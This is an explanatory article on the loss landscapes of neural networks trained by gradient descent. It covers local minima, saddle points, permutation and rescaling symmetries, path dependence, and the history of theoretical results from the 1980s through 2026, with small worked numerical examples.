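# Local minima and redundancy in neural networks trained by gradient descent

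## What training does, and what counts as a minimum or as redundancy

Gradient descent is the standard method for training artificial neural networks. It starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which should slightly reduce the network's error. Because each step uses only local information, training can stop at weights that no small change improves, even though better weights exist elsewhere. Trained networks also tend to contain more than one copy of the same mechanism, and two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce different networks. These effects are called local minima, redundancy and path dependence, respectively, and each term has both a strict and a loose use.

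### The network, the loss and the update

A neural network is a function whose output depends on an input x and on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A simple kind has one hidden layer, a row of n units between input and output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Unit j multiplies the input by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. Its readout weight aⱼ sets the strength and sign of the unit's contribution to the output. Two common activations are ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Deeper networks feed each layer's output into the next. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, add attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text.

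The loss is the number that training is meant to lower. It is the average, over the training examples, of a measure of how wrong the output is. When the target is a number, the usual measure is the squared difference between the output and the target. For a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), the measure is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

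The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves all the weights against it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

For a small enough step, gradient descent lowers the loss by about the step size times the squared length of the gradient. Each such step therefore reduces the loss unless the gradient is zero, in which case the weights stop moving. Because small steps never raise the loss, they never cross a region of higher loss to reach a lower one.

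Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the training data, which takes far too much computation to repeat at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and a single step can raise the full loss. Language models are mostly trained with Adam, a related method that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Plain SGD has done much worse at training them, and *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) attributes this gap largely to step sizes that were too small.

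Glukhov (2024) explains in *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning* that noise also keeps the weights from settling exactly at a minimum. If one weight is at distance d from a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, a step of size η changes d to (1 − ηλ)d plus η times the noise. The first term shrinks the distance while the noise keeps adding to it, and the two effects balance when the variance of d is roughly η/(2λ) times the variance of the noise. The weight therefore keeps moving within a small region around the minimum, and this region narrows as the step size falls. This is one reason practitioners lower the step size, or learning rate, late in training.

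### Minima, saddle points and plateaus

Researchers picture the loss as a surface over all possible settings of the weights, called the loss landscape. A critical point is a setting at which the gradient is zero. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a global minimum as a setting with the lowest possible loss, and a local minimum as a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any other setting in some small neighborhood. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, with the loss rising in some directions and falling in others. A spurious, or bad, local minimum has a higher loss than the global minimum.

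The gradient is zero at every critical point, so telling the types apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If all are positive, the critical point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. If some are zero and the rest positive, the Hessian alone does not determine whether the point is a local minimum.

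Sun and colleagues' simplest example has two weights, v and w, whose product should equal 1. The loss is (1 − vw)², and its gradient components are −2w(1 − vw) and −2v(1 − vw). Both are zero at the origin and all along the curve vw = 1. The Hessian has 2w² and 2v² on its diagonal and 4vw − 2 in both off-diagonal entries.

| Point (v, w) | Loss | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
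| (0, 0) | 1 | −2 and 2 | saddle point |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 4 | global minimum |
| (2, ½) | 0 | 0 and 8.5 | global minimum |

At the origin, the loss falls if v and w increase together and rises if one increases and the other decreases. At each minimum, the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the product vw stays at 1 and the function and its loss don't change. The other eigenvalue is about twice as large at (2, ½) as at (1, 1), although both settings compute the same function, so a difference in curvature need not reflect a difference in what the network does.

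The Hessian also cannot show whether a local minimum is global, because it describes the loss only near that point. In another example from Sun and colleagues, the loss is (1 − vφ(w))², with φ(w) = −(w − 1)²/8. At (1, 1) the loss is 1, the gradient is zero and the eigenvalues are 0 and ½, with the same signs as at the minima in the table. For any positive v the product vφ(w) is zero or negative, so no nearby point has a loss below 1. Yet the loss is 0 at v = −8 and w = 2. A flat path leads out of this bad minimum, because with w held at 1, v can decrease below zero without changing the loss, and moving w in either direction from there lowers it. Duplicating a unit in a larger network also creates lines of constant loss, which matter in the theory of bad minima.

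A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely moves because the gradient is small. In the first example, suppose training starts at v = w = 0.0005, close to the saddle, with a step size of 0.1. Both weights grow by about 20% per step, but they start so small that after 25 steps the loss has only fallen from 1 to 0.995. After 50 steps it is below 0.001. Someone who stopped at step 25 might wrongly conclude that training had converged to a local minimum.

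Something similar can happen in transformers. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves, for a simplified transformer, that parameter settings with which the model predicts from too few preceding tokens are nearly critical points, meaning that the gradient there approaches zero as the context length and the weights grow. On this account, a transformer that learns in stages moves from one such point to the next.

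### Training loss, new data and early stopping

Everything so far concerns the loss on the training examples, but a network is meant to do well on examples it has not seen. The loss on held-out data is the test loss, and it can be much higher than the training loss. A network with enough weights could reach zero training loss, a global minimum, by storing every training answer, and still return nonsense for all other inputs. If some of the training answers are wrong, the network has to reproduce those mistakes to reach zero.

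Sun and colleagues split the test error into three parts. Representation error remains because no setting of the weights fits the task perfectly. Optimization error is the difference between the training loss reached and the lowest one possible. Generalization error comes from the difference between the training data and new data. Escaping a bad local minimum reduces only the optimization error and may increase the generalization error.

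This has become more pressing for language models because computing power grows much faster than the supply of web text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) find that with existing training recipes, making more passes over a fixed text or adding parameters eventually causes overfitting, where the model keeps improving on the text it has seen but gets worse on new text.

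Optimization error has two sources, which Sun and colleagues also separate. Training may not have converged yet, and the weights may settle at a poor point, leaving a gap that would remain even if training ran forever. Only the second involves local minima, and for large language models the first is usually substantial. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that the most efficient use of a computing budget is to stop training when the loss is about 10% above what the same model would eventually reach. Compared with stopping at 2%, this reaches a given loss with a model 2.7 times larger, but with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less computation. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) similarly recommended training a very large model, stopping well short of convergence, and then shrinking it.

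A flat loss curve at the end of a run does not show that the weights have reached a minimum. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards zero, and *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) points out that the loss must then stop changing wherever the weights are. The size of the gradient is not a reliable test either. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) notes that when a model sees most of its text only once, the gradients measured on batches should not approach zero even near a minimum, because the next token is never fully predictable. In long runs, they grow towards the end. Defazio's explanation involves weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In layers that rescale their outputs to a standard size, weight decay pushes the ratio of gradient length to weight length towards √(2 × decay strength ÷ learning rate), which rises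 as the learning rate falls.

People who say a language model is at a "local optimum" usually mean that more training of the same kind would improve it little. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has reached a critical point, let alone a minimum.

### Three kinds of redundancy

Many different weight settings can compute one and the same function. The output of the one-layer network above is a sum over its units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Exchange two units, along with their incoming and readout weights, and the function is unchanged while the weights sit at a different point of the landscape. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings: 6 for three units, 3,628,800 for ten, and a number of more than 13,000 digits for 4,096. (If some units are identical, swapping them gives the same point again, and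 the number of distinct points is smaller.)

The counts for separate hidden layers multiply. For LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, Glukhov gives 120! · 80! · 10!. The 10! seems to be a mistake, since each of the ten output units stands for a particular digit and they cannot be swapped. Without that factor, every minimum still has about 5 × 10³¹⁷ copies.

Permuting hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged with any activation, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, while other symmetries depend on the activation. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its readout also preserves the function. With tanh, flipping the signs of all three does. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), discrete symmetries such as permutation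 replicate a minimum, while continuous ones such as rescaling stretch it into a connected set, like the curve vw = 1.

Transformers have both sorts of redundancy. The attention heads in a layer, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, can be swapped without changing the output. Within a head, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix changes nothing if the other is multiplied by the inverse on the matching side.

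Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, permutations and sign flips account for all the ways a tanh network can compute the same function. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. For example, units that compute ReLU(0·x + 0) and ReLU(0·x − 1) both output zero for every input, but neither reordering nor rescaling turns one into the other.

Even a network of the smallest possible size has all its reorderings, so having them does not mean that a network has spare units. Duplicate units, by contrast, can be merged to save units. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) defines them exactly for one hidden layer. A duplicate group consists of units with the same incoming weights and bias, whose readouts add up to the readout of the single unit they replace. For example, one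 unit with readout 6 can be split into two with readouts 2 and 4, or 10 and −4, without changing the function. Deleting the unit with readout 2 does change the function, because the remaining unit's readout is still 4 rather than 6.

Some parts of a network can be removed without changing its output. Theiss and colleagues describe two kinds: zero groups, which are identical units whose readouts cancel, such as 5 and −5, and constant units, which ignore the input and add a fixed amount to the output. A set of constant units can be removed if their amounts cancel. Parts of real networks are seldom so exactly redundant, and researchers call a unit, head or layer removable if the loss hardly rises without it. That judgment depends on how large a rise they tolerate and on the test data, since a unit that responds only to Finnish text would seem removable in a test on English.

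Overparameterization, the usual term for having more capacity than needed, also has two meanings. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) uses it for a network wider than a given function requires, and distinguishes this from the more common sense of having many parameters relative to the data. A network can have many parameters relative to its data and still need every unit to compute its function.

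### Path dependence in weights and in behavior

Path dependence means that the final network depends on the course of training, including the random start, the order of the data, and choices made early on. The final weights nearly always depend on the path, often harmlessly. The loss (1 − vw)², which is zero wherever vw = 1, shows why. As the steps become very small, gradient descent leaves v² − w² unchanged, so the starting weights determine where on the curve vw = 1 training ends. From (0.5, 0.5) the weights go to (1, 1), and from (2, 0.1) to about (2.06, 0.49). The product is 1 in both cases, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

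A network's behavior can also depend on the path training takes. Suppose that every red object in the training set is round and every round object is red. A network that sorts by color and a network that sorts by shape then have the same training loss, and the same test loss if the test data share the pattern, but they classify a red cube differently. If chance events early in training decide which rule a network learns, its behavior on such objects depends on the path even though its loss is the same either way.

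The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* uses "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of training, especially on inputs unlike the training data. It separately discusses whether runs differ in their representations, the internal patterns of activity that encode an input. Two networks can behave alike even when their representations differ by more than a reordering of units. Some researchers instead study whether two runs ended in the same basin of the loss landscape, a region where the loss does not rise along a straight line between trained networks.

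These comparisons can give different answers for the same pair of networks. One clear disagreement between two models is enough to show dependence in behavior, but, as a commenter on the post observes, ruling it out would require showing that the models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

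## 1969 to 2015: from fear of local minima to saddle points

### Hill-climbing and the first theory

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can compute. The 1988 reissue added an epilogue on the new methods for training networks with several layers, which they saw as a form of hill-climbing. They complained that supporters of these methods "speak as though becoming trapped on local maxima were rarely a serious problem" (quoted by Sun and colleagues). Hill-climbing maximizes a measure of success, so its local maxima correspond to the local minima of a loss. Minsky and Papert conjectured that learning would become intractable as the number of inputs grew.

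Supporters of gradient descent answered from experience. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method for multilayer networks with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They conceded that it might miss the global minimum, but reported that their networks very rarely got stuck at a much worse one. They had seen this only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that a few more connections would add dimensions to the weight space, providing paths around the barriers.

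At the time, researchers had definite theoretical results only for simple cases. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik analyzed linear networks, whose units output a weighted sum of their inputs with no activation function. They found that the squared loss of a linear network with one hidden layer has saddle points but no spurious local minima.

A small case shows why. Suppose the inputs average zero and vary independently along three perpendicular directions, with variances 5, 3 and 1, and a network with a single hidden unit has to reproduce them. The unit can pass on only one direction, so the loss is the variance of the other two. Apart from rescalings of the weights, there are four kinds of critical point:

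| Direction the unit passes on | Loss | Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Variance 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Variance 1 | 8 | 2 |
| None (all weights zero) | 9 | 3 |

In the second row, tilting the unit slightly toward the direction with variance 5 lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle. Each better direction that the unit leaves out adds one way to lower the loss, so critical points with higher loss have more downhill directions. Researchers later looked for this pattern in nonlinear networks.

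In 2016 Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that linear networks of any depth also have no spurious minima. But the deeper ones have saddle points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. For example, with three weights in a chain and the loss (1 − uvw)², every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the surface there is much flatter than with two weights.

Two other results suggested the opposite. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this efficiently for every dataset. This result concerns the worst case, though, and Blum and Rivest also gave an example in which a more powerful network is easier to train.

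In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996), Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed that the number of local minima for a single neuron with an S-shaped activation and a squared loss can grow exponentially with the number of weights. In their construction, each training example has only one nonzero input, so the total loss is a sum of separate terms, one per weight. If each term has two minima, every combination of them is a minimum of the total loss, so 20 weights give 2²⁰, or about a million, minima. With the logarithmic loss that matches this activation instead of the squared loss, the same neuron has no spurious minima.

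### Pretraining and the starting point

Training was unreliable in practice, which kept researchers worried about local minima. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s had a reputation for being finicky, which helped turn the field toward methods whose loss has no spurious minima.

When deep networks returned in the 2000s, many researchers trained them in two stages. They first used unsupervised pretraining, which set the weights one layer at a time by teaching each layer to encode its input without labels, and then ran ordinary gradient descent on labeled examples. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Dumitru Erhan and colleagues trained many networks on images of handwritten digits, some pretrained and some started from random weights, and projected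 the networks' outputs on test images into two dimensions. The two groups occupied separate regions, and within each group the runs moved apart as training went on. The pretrained networks made fewer test errors, and their results varied less across random seeds.

Erhan and colleagues also trained networks on a long stream of examples, replacing a different portion each time. Replacing examples near the beginning changed the final network's outputs more than replacing later ones.

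So the starting point affected the outcome. At equal training loss, the pretrained networks still did better on test data than the randomly initialized ones, so much of their advantage was in lower generalization error. The difference in outcome therefore doesn't show that random starts led to bad minima of the training loss.

Plots of this kind can also mislead. Breuel (2015), in *On the Convergence of SGD Training of Neural Networks*, trained 100 networks with 100 hidden units each on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made a similar projection of their outputs. After the first phase of training, each network seemed stuck in its own minimum. Breuel followed a few of them more closely and found them moving slowly toward a common center. Two networks were still clearly apart after 500 passes over the data, at an error rate of about 0.15%.

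### The saddle-point argument

By 2014 researchers were getting good results from much larger networks trained from random weights, without pretraining. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that intuition from two or three dimensions had misled the field. In their view, bad local minima are very rare in high dimensions, and saddle points are the real obstacle.

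The argument begins with the signs of the Hessian's n eigenvalues, one for each weight, at a critical point. If these signs were independent fair coin flips, all of them would be positive, as at a local minimum, with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three weights, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. Even if each eigenvalue were positive with probability 99%, all of them would be positive with probability about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 weights and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 10,000.

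On its own, this would suggest that there are hardly any minima of any kind. The second step is that the odds depend on the loss. Alan Bray and David Dean had worked this out in 2007 for Gaussian random fields, which are random functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. At a critical point of such a function, a histogram of the eigenvalues is shaped like a semicircle, whose center depends on the loss. When the center is at zero, half of the eigenvalues are negative. At lower losses the semicircle shifts to the right, and near the global minimum all of it is above zero.

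The loss at a critical point therefore almost determines its index, the share of eigenvalues that are negative. In n dimensions, the probability that the index differs noticeably from the value predicted by the loss is exponentially small in n. A critical point with high loss is almost certainly a saddle, and the local minima all have losses close to that of the global minimum.

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave this way by looking for critical points in small networks trained on shrunken images. They used Newton's method, which finds critical points of every type. For MNIST, they started 100 searches near weights that a network had passed through during training and another 100 at random weights. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they started from networks that had trained for 10 to 300 passes over the data. In both cases the index rose with the loss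 along a narrow curve, as Bray and Dean's theory predicts. But the eigenvalues did not form a semicircle, and many lay close to zero.

Newton's method divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. This speeds up progress in flat directions but reverses the step where the curvature is negative. For example, the loss 5x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, with curvatures of 10 and −2. Newton's method jumps straight to this saddle from any starting point, so it is useful for finding saddles but bad for training.

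Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead. In the example, this sets x to zero and doubles y, so the weights move away from the saddle and the loss falls. They tried the method on a network with seven hidden layers, trained to compress and reconstruct digits. After SGD stalled at a squared error of 1.0, switching to the new method lowered the error to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. SGD had therefore not stalled at a minimum in this case. A saddle could explain the stall, but so could any long flat stretch.

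### Are the signs independent?

Treating the signs of the eigenvalues as independent coin flips is a simplification even for Bray and Dean's random functions, because the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix tend not to lie close together. In the standard Gaussian model of such a matrix, centered at zero, the dependence between signs strengthens the argument by making it less likely that all the eigenvalues are positive. A matrix with two rows has two positive eigenvalues about 15% of the time rather than 25%. David Dean and Satya Majumdar showed in 2006 that, for large n, the probability that all n eigenvalues are positive shrinks roughly as 3 to the power −n²/4, far faster than 2⁻ⁿ.

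Networks depart from the model in a different way, which the squared loss makes visible. If r is the error on one example, the Hessian of r² is

2(∇r)(∇r)ᵀ + 2r × (Hessian of r)

where ∇r is the gradient of the error. The first term never has a negative eigenvalue. Averaged over fewer examples than there are weights, it also has many eigenvalues equal to zero (assuming one output per example). All the negative curvature comes from the second term, which shrinks along with the errors. The index should therefore tend to fall with the loss, whether or not any of the signs are random.

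Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri built a random model from these two parts in 2017. In *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (2020), Frye considers it a better match for real networks than Bray and Dean's model, because the Hessians of real networks have many zero eigenvalues, a few large positive ones, and negative ones that are fewer and smaller.

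Neither model rules out bad minima in a particular network, because a statement about typical random functions can be true even if the functions that come from actual networks and data are exceptions. Frye gives a simple example in which the biases in a ReLU layer are so negative that every unit outputs zero for every input. Small changes to the weights then have no effect, so the loss is flat however high it is. Later proofs showed that networks with smooth activations can also have spurious minima.

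### Points that only looked critical

Frye set out to extend Dauphin's and Pennington's experiments to larger networks, but his early attempts to reproduce them seemed to fail because the gradient did not shrink to zero. He first suspected errors in his code, so he tested it on linear networks, where Baldi and Hornik's analysis gives the critical points exactly. After corrections, the search for critical points worked on linear networks but still failed on nonlinear ones.

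Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, traced the failure to what they call gradient-flat points. At these points the gradient g is not zero, but its product with the Hessian, Hg, is zero. After a small step p, the gradient is approximately g + Hp, and Newton's method solves for the p that makes this zero. When Hg = 0, no step can cancel any part of g, so the method can do no better than stay where it is.

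One dimension of their own example shows the problem. The function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has the gradient x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2 the gradient is about 3.3 and slightly larger on either side. A search that minimizes the size of the gradient can stop there, while gradient descent on the function itself would continue downhill to −3.

Frye and colleagues then ran 100 searches of 500 steps each on a small network that reconstructed images of digits reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14% of the runs ended at likely critical points, while 28% ended in gradient-flat regions and 58% ended at neither. In 99 of the 100 runs, the search passed through a point where at least half of the gradient lay in directions that the Hessian maps to zero.

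When they plotted index against loss at the flattest points along these runs, they saw the familiar rising curve, although most of the points were not critical. The few points that were likely critical did not fall on the curve. They had a low index, but their loss was as high as that of a network with all weights set to zero. Frye concludes in his dissertation that the earlier results "need an asterisk".

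It is hard to say exactly how much of the earlier evidence this undermines. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient had to be for them to count a point as critical. Pennington and Bahri did, and their cutoff fell in the middle of the range where most of the points Frye and colleagues found were not actually critical. The networks in the 2020 experiments were also tiny. Frye and colleagues say their results call into question the numerical evidence that training avoids bad minima, but that it may still avoid them in practice. They did find a bad local minimum in a network with more than enough parameters to fit 50 randomly labeled digits.

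### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the claim about minima from the structure of a network instead of from an analogy with random functions. They began by writing the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input to the output through one unit in every layer, and contributes

input × (1 if every unit on the path is active, otherwise 0) × product of the weights along the path

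A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output has 1,000 such paths but only 210 weights. To make the sum tractable, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that

- the input values on different paths are independent normal variables, although in this example each input feeds 100 paths;
- every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the input;
- a much smaller set of distinct weights can stand in for all of them, ten instead of 210 here, and these are spread evenly over the network;
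- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

For the third assumption they cited findings that up to 95% of a large network's parameters could be redundant.

Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physics model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. Mathematicians had already counted the critical points of this energy. For large systems, the lowest critical points lie in a band just above the global minimum. Local minima dominate at the bottom of the band, followed by saddles with one downhill direction, then two, and so on. The number of local minima above the band falls exponentially with the size of the system. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends up in this band, where the minima are about equally good on test data. They added that looking for the global minimum was pointless in practice, because the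 global minimum often overfits.

The assumptions are severe, as Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged. Once a path's activity no longer depends on the input, averaging replaces the on-off switch with a constant, and the nonlinearity disappears. Sun and colleagues point out that this leaves essentially a multilayer linear network. In the follow-up *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked whether anyone could drop some of the assumptions.

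In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the calculation beyond ReLU, and say that doing so exposed both strengths and weaknesses of spin-glass models. Later work used a weaker assumption. In *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), Baskerville compares the spacing between neighboring eigenvalues in real networks' Hessians with that in random matrices. The spacings agree, even though the overall distribution of the eigenvalues looks nothing like a semicircle. This supports using random matrices to model the Hessian at small scales, but it does not support the specific band of minima that the spin-glass model predicts.

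### The straight-line test

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, took a more direct approach. They trained a network, drew a straight line through weight space from the initial weights θ₀ to the final weights θ₁, and measured the loss at points along it:

L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁), for α from 0 to 1

If training had to get around high barriers, some of them might show up as bumps in the loss along the line. The loss went down without bumps for fully connected networks with three different activations and for a recurrent network trained on text. A convolutional network for images had one low, wide barrier near the start, possibly because its initial weights were too large. In a generative model of digits, the line passed through a second minimum with high loss, which SGD had stayed far from.

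The test found an easy path in the fully connected and recurrent networks, but SGD doesn't follow that straight line, which can only be drawn once the endpoint is known. Goodfellow and colleagues chose models that were known to perform well, so they note that the results could mean either that SGD never encounters serious obstacles or that it succeeds only on problems without them.

The test is also poor at detecting saddle points. For the loss (1 − vw)², the line from the saddle at the origin to the minimum at (1, 1) runs smoothly downhill, although training that starts near the saddle stalls at first. But the line between the minima at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) passes through the origin, where the loss rises to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues found barriers of this kind between networks trained with different seeds. They interpreted the barriers as a sign that the networks had left the same saddle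 in different ways and reached similar results.

They disagreed with Dauphin and colleagues about what slows training down. In additional experiments away from the line, they found a ravine that shaped the path of SGD, but no sign that saddle points or local minima slowed it down. They blamed slow training on noise in the gradient and poor conditioning, meaning that the curvature varies so much between directions that a step size safe for the steepest one is far too small for the flattest.

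Tiffany Vlaar and Jonathan Frankle later varied the data, initialization and optimizer in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (2022), and found that the shape of the line did not indicate how test accuracy changed.

### Why different seeds reach similar losses

Throughout this work, researchers observed that training a large network several times from different random weights usually produces similar final losses. Choromanska and colleagues cited this as their reason for studying the loss landscape. In their model, nearly all the minima that training can reach have losses in a narrow band just above the lowest one, which would explain the similarity. On this view, similar losses are a sign that each run has come close to the optimum.

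Kaarel Hänni, posting as kh, rejects this inference in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* (2024). He claims that gradient descent falls well short of the global optimum, and that the similarity follows from the law of large numbers. A network could learn many separate structures, each useful for some part of the task, and each run learns any given structure with a certain probability. The loss is roughly a sum of the effects of these many chance outcomes, so it varies little between runs in relative terms.

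Suppose there are 10,000 equally valuable structures and a run learns each with probability 0.7, independently of the others. An average run then misses 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 46. Any two runs would have almost the same loss, and both would be far from the best possible network, which misses none. Even the best of 1,000 runs would probably miss around 2,850, so you could not discover that a much better network exists by retraining with new seeds.

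With only ten structures, a run would miss three on average, give or take 1.4, and the losses would differ a lot between runs. Under either explanation, then, results should become more consistent as networks grow. Choromanska and colleagues cite this pattern in support of their model, but it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Breuel had proposed something similar in 2015. He described training as the optimization of many largely unrelated functions. For instance, the weights that separate 4s from 9s have little to do with those that separate 0s from 8s. How quickly each subproblem improves depends on how often relevant examples come up. But in his account the slow subproblems are still converging, so longer training would let them finish, whereas in Hänni's a run can miss a structure permanently. Breuel also notes that very small networks trained on problems like XOR (output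 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) do get stuck in local minima.

Hänni's argument also has a weak point in its assumption that chance events in training are independent. If learning one structure made many others much more or less likely, these events would no longer average out, and the losses could differ widely even in a large network. He acknowledges that structures may interact and combine, but does not measure how strongly. He also makes an exception for the training loss of heavily overparameterized networks, which can get close to its minimum.

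He cites research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that work well inside a trained network, as a counterexample to the view that training finds the best weights. As he recalls the findings, retraining such a subnetwork alone from new random weights gives a much worse loss. If so, good weights for the small network exist and training from a random start misses them. This compares a trained network with a known better solution of the same size, which rerunning training with different seeds cannot do.

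## From 2016: when bad local minima exist and how extra width removes them

The spin-glass argument rested on assumptions that no real network meets. From 2016 on, theorists tried instead to prove results about the loss of actual networks. Some proofs rule out spurious minima in linear or extremely wide networks, while others construct such minima in ordinary ReLU networks.

### Linear networks

Kawaguchi proved that linear networks of any depth have no spurious minima under the squared loss. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) extended this result to other losses in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. Their version requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. It also requires the loss to be differentiable, and every critical point to be a global minimum when a single matrix replaces the whole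 network.

They also give a test for telling saddles from minima. A linear network multiplies its input by a product of weight matrices, P. You can differentiate the loss with respect to P as if each entry of P could change freely. A critical point of the network is a global minimum if this derivative is zero there and a saddle if it isn't. For the loss (1 − vw)², P is vw and the derivative is −2(1 − vw). This equals −2 at the origin, which is a saddle, and 0 along the curve vw = 1, where the minima are.

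Linear networks can only compute linear functions, though, so neither theorem covers the networks people use.

### Very wide networks

Other favorable theorems apply to networks with a nonlinear activation, but only if they have an enormous number of units. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network trains when it is so wide that its weights barely change.

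Suppose a network has n hidden units with output weights of size 1/√n. Moving one unit's incoming weights by a small distance δ changes the output by about δ/√n. If every unit's incoming weights move by 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 units, each unit's incoming weights have to move only 0.01, although their initial values are of order 1. Over these short distances, the output is almost a linear function of the weights.

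Let r be the list of the network's errors on the training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the errors according to

dr/dt = −Kr

The entry of K for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on those two examples with respect to the weights. This matrix is called the neural tangent kernel, and in a wide enough network it hardly changes during training. If its smallest eigenvalue is λ > 0, the length of r shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), and the training loss goes to zero. Training can't get stuck at a nonzero loss, because the gradient of the loss is zero only where Kr = 0, which means r = 0.

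Simon Du and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2018 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that no two training inputs are parallel. The width they needed grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would require on the order of 10¹⁸ units, ignoring constant factors. Later proofs lowered the required width, but they also depend on the weights barely moving, which is a more basic limitation. The hidden units then keep computing nearly the same random features they started with, and training only adjusts how the network combines them, whereas practical networks change their features a great deal.

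The mean-field limit allows for this. The readouts have size 1/n, so the output is an average over units, and each unit has to move a distance of order 1 to change the output appreciably. As n grows, one can describe the network by the distribution of its units over all possible weights. The squared loss is a convex function of this distribution. For example, if a network takes 99% of its units from a bad network and 1% from a perfect one, its output is the weighted average of the two outputs, and its loss is lower than the bad network's.

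However, gradient descent can only adjust existing units gradually, not insert units from a perfect network. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that these adjustments are enough to reach a global minimum in the limit of infinitely many units, provided that training converges and the units initially cover all directions. Some unit then always starts close to where a new one would help.

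Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli point out in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) that such limits give little guidance on how wide a finite network has to be. The guarantees also cover only the training loss, not performance on new data.

### Bad minima on almost any dataset

Yun and colleagues also proved a negative result, which holds for a ReLU network of any width from two units up. A small example shows how it works. Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, and the network

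f(x) = ⅙ ReLU(x + 2) + ⅙ ReLU(−x + 2)

Both units receive positive values on all three inputs, and the network outputs ⅔ each time. After any small change to the weights, both units stay active, so the network still computes a straight line on the data. The best-fitting straight line is the constant ⅔, with a mean squared error of 2/9. No small change can therefore lower the loss, so this is a local minimum. The same network could fit the data exactly by computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|.

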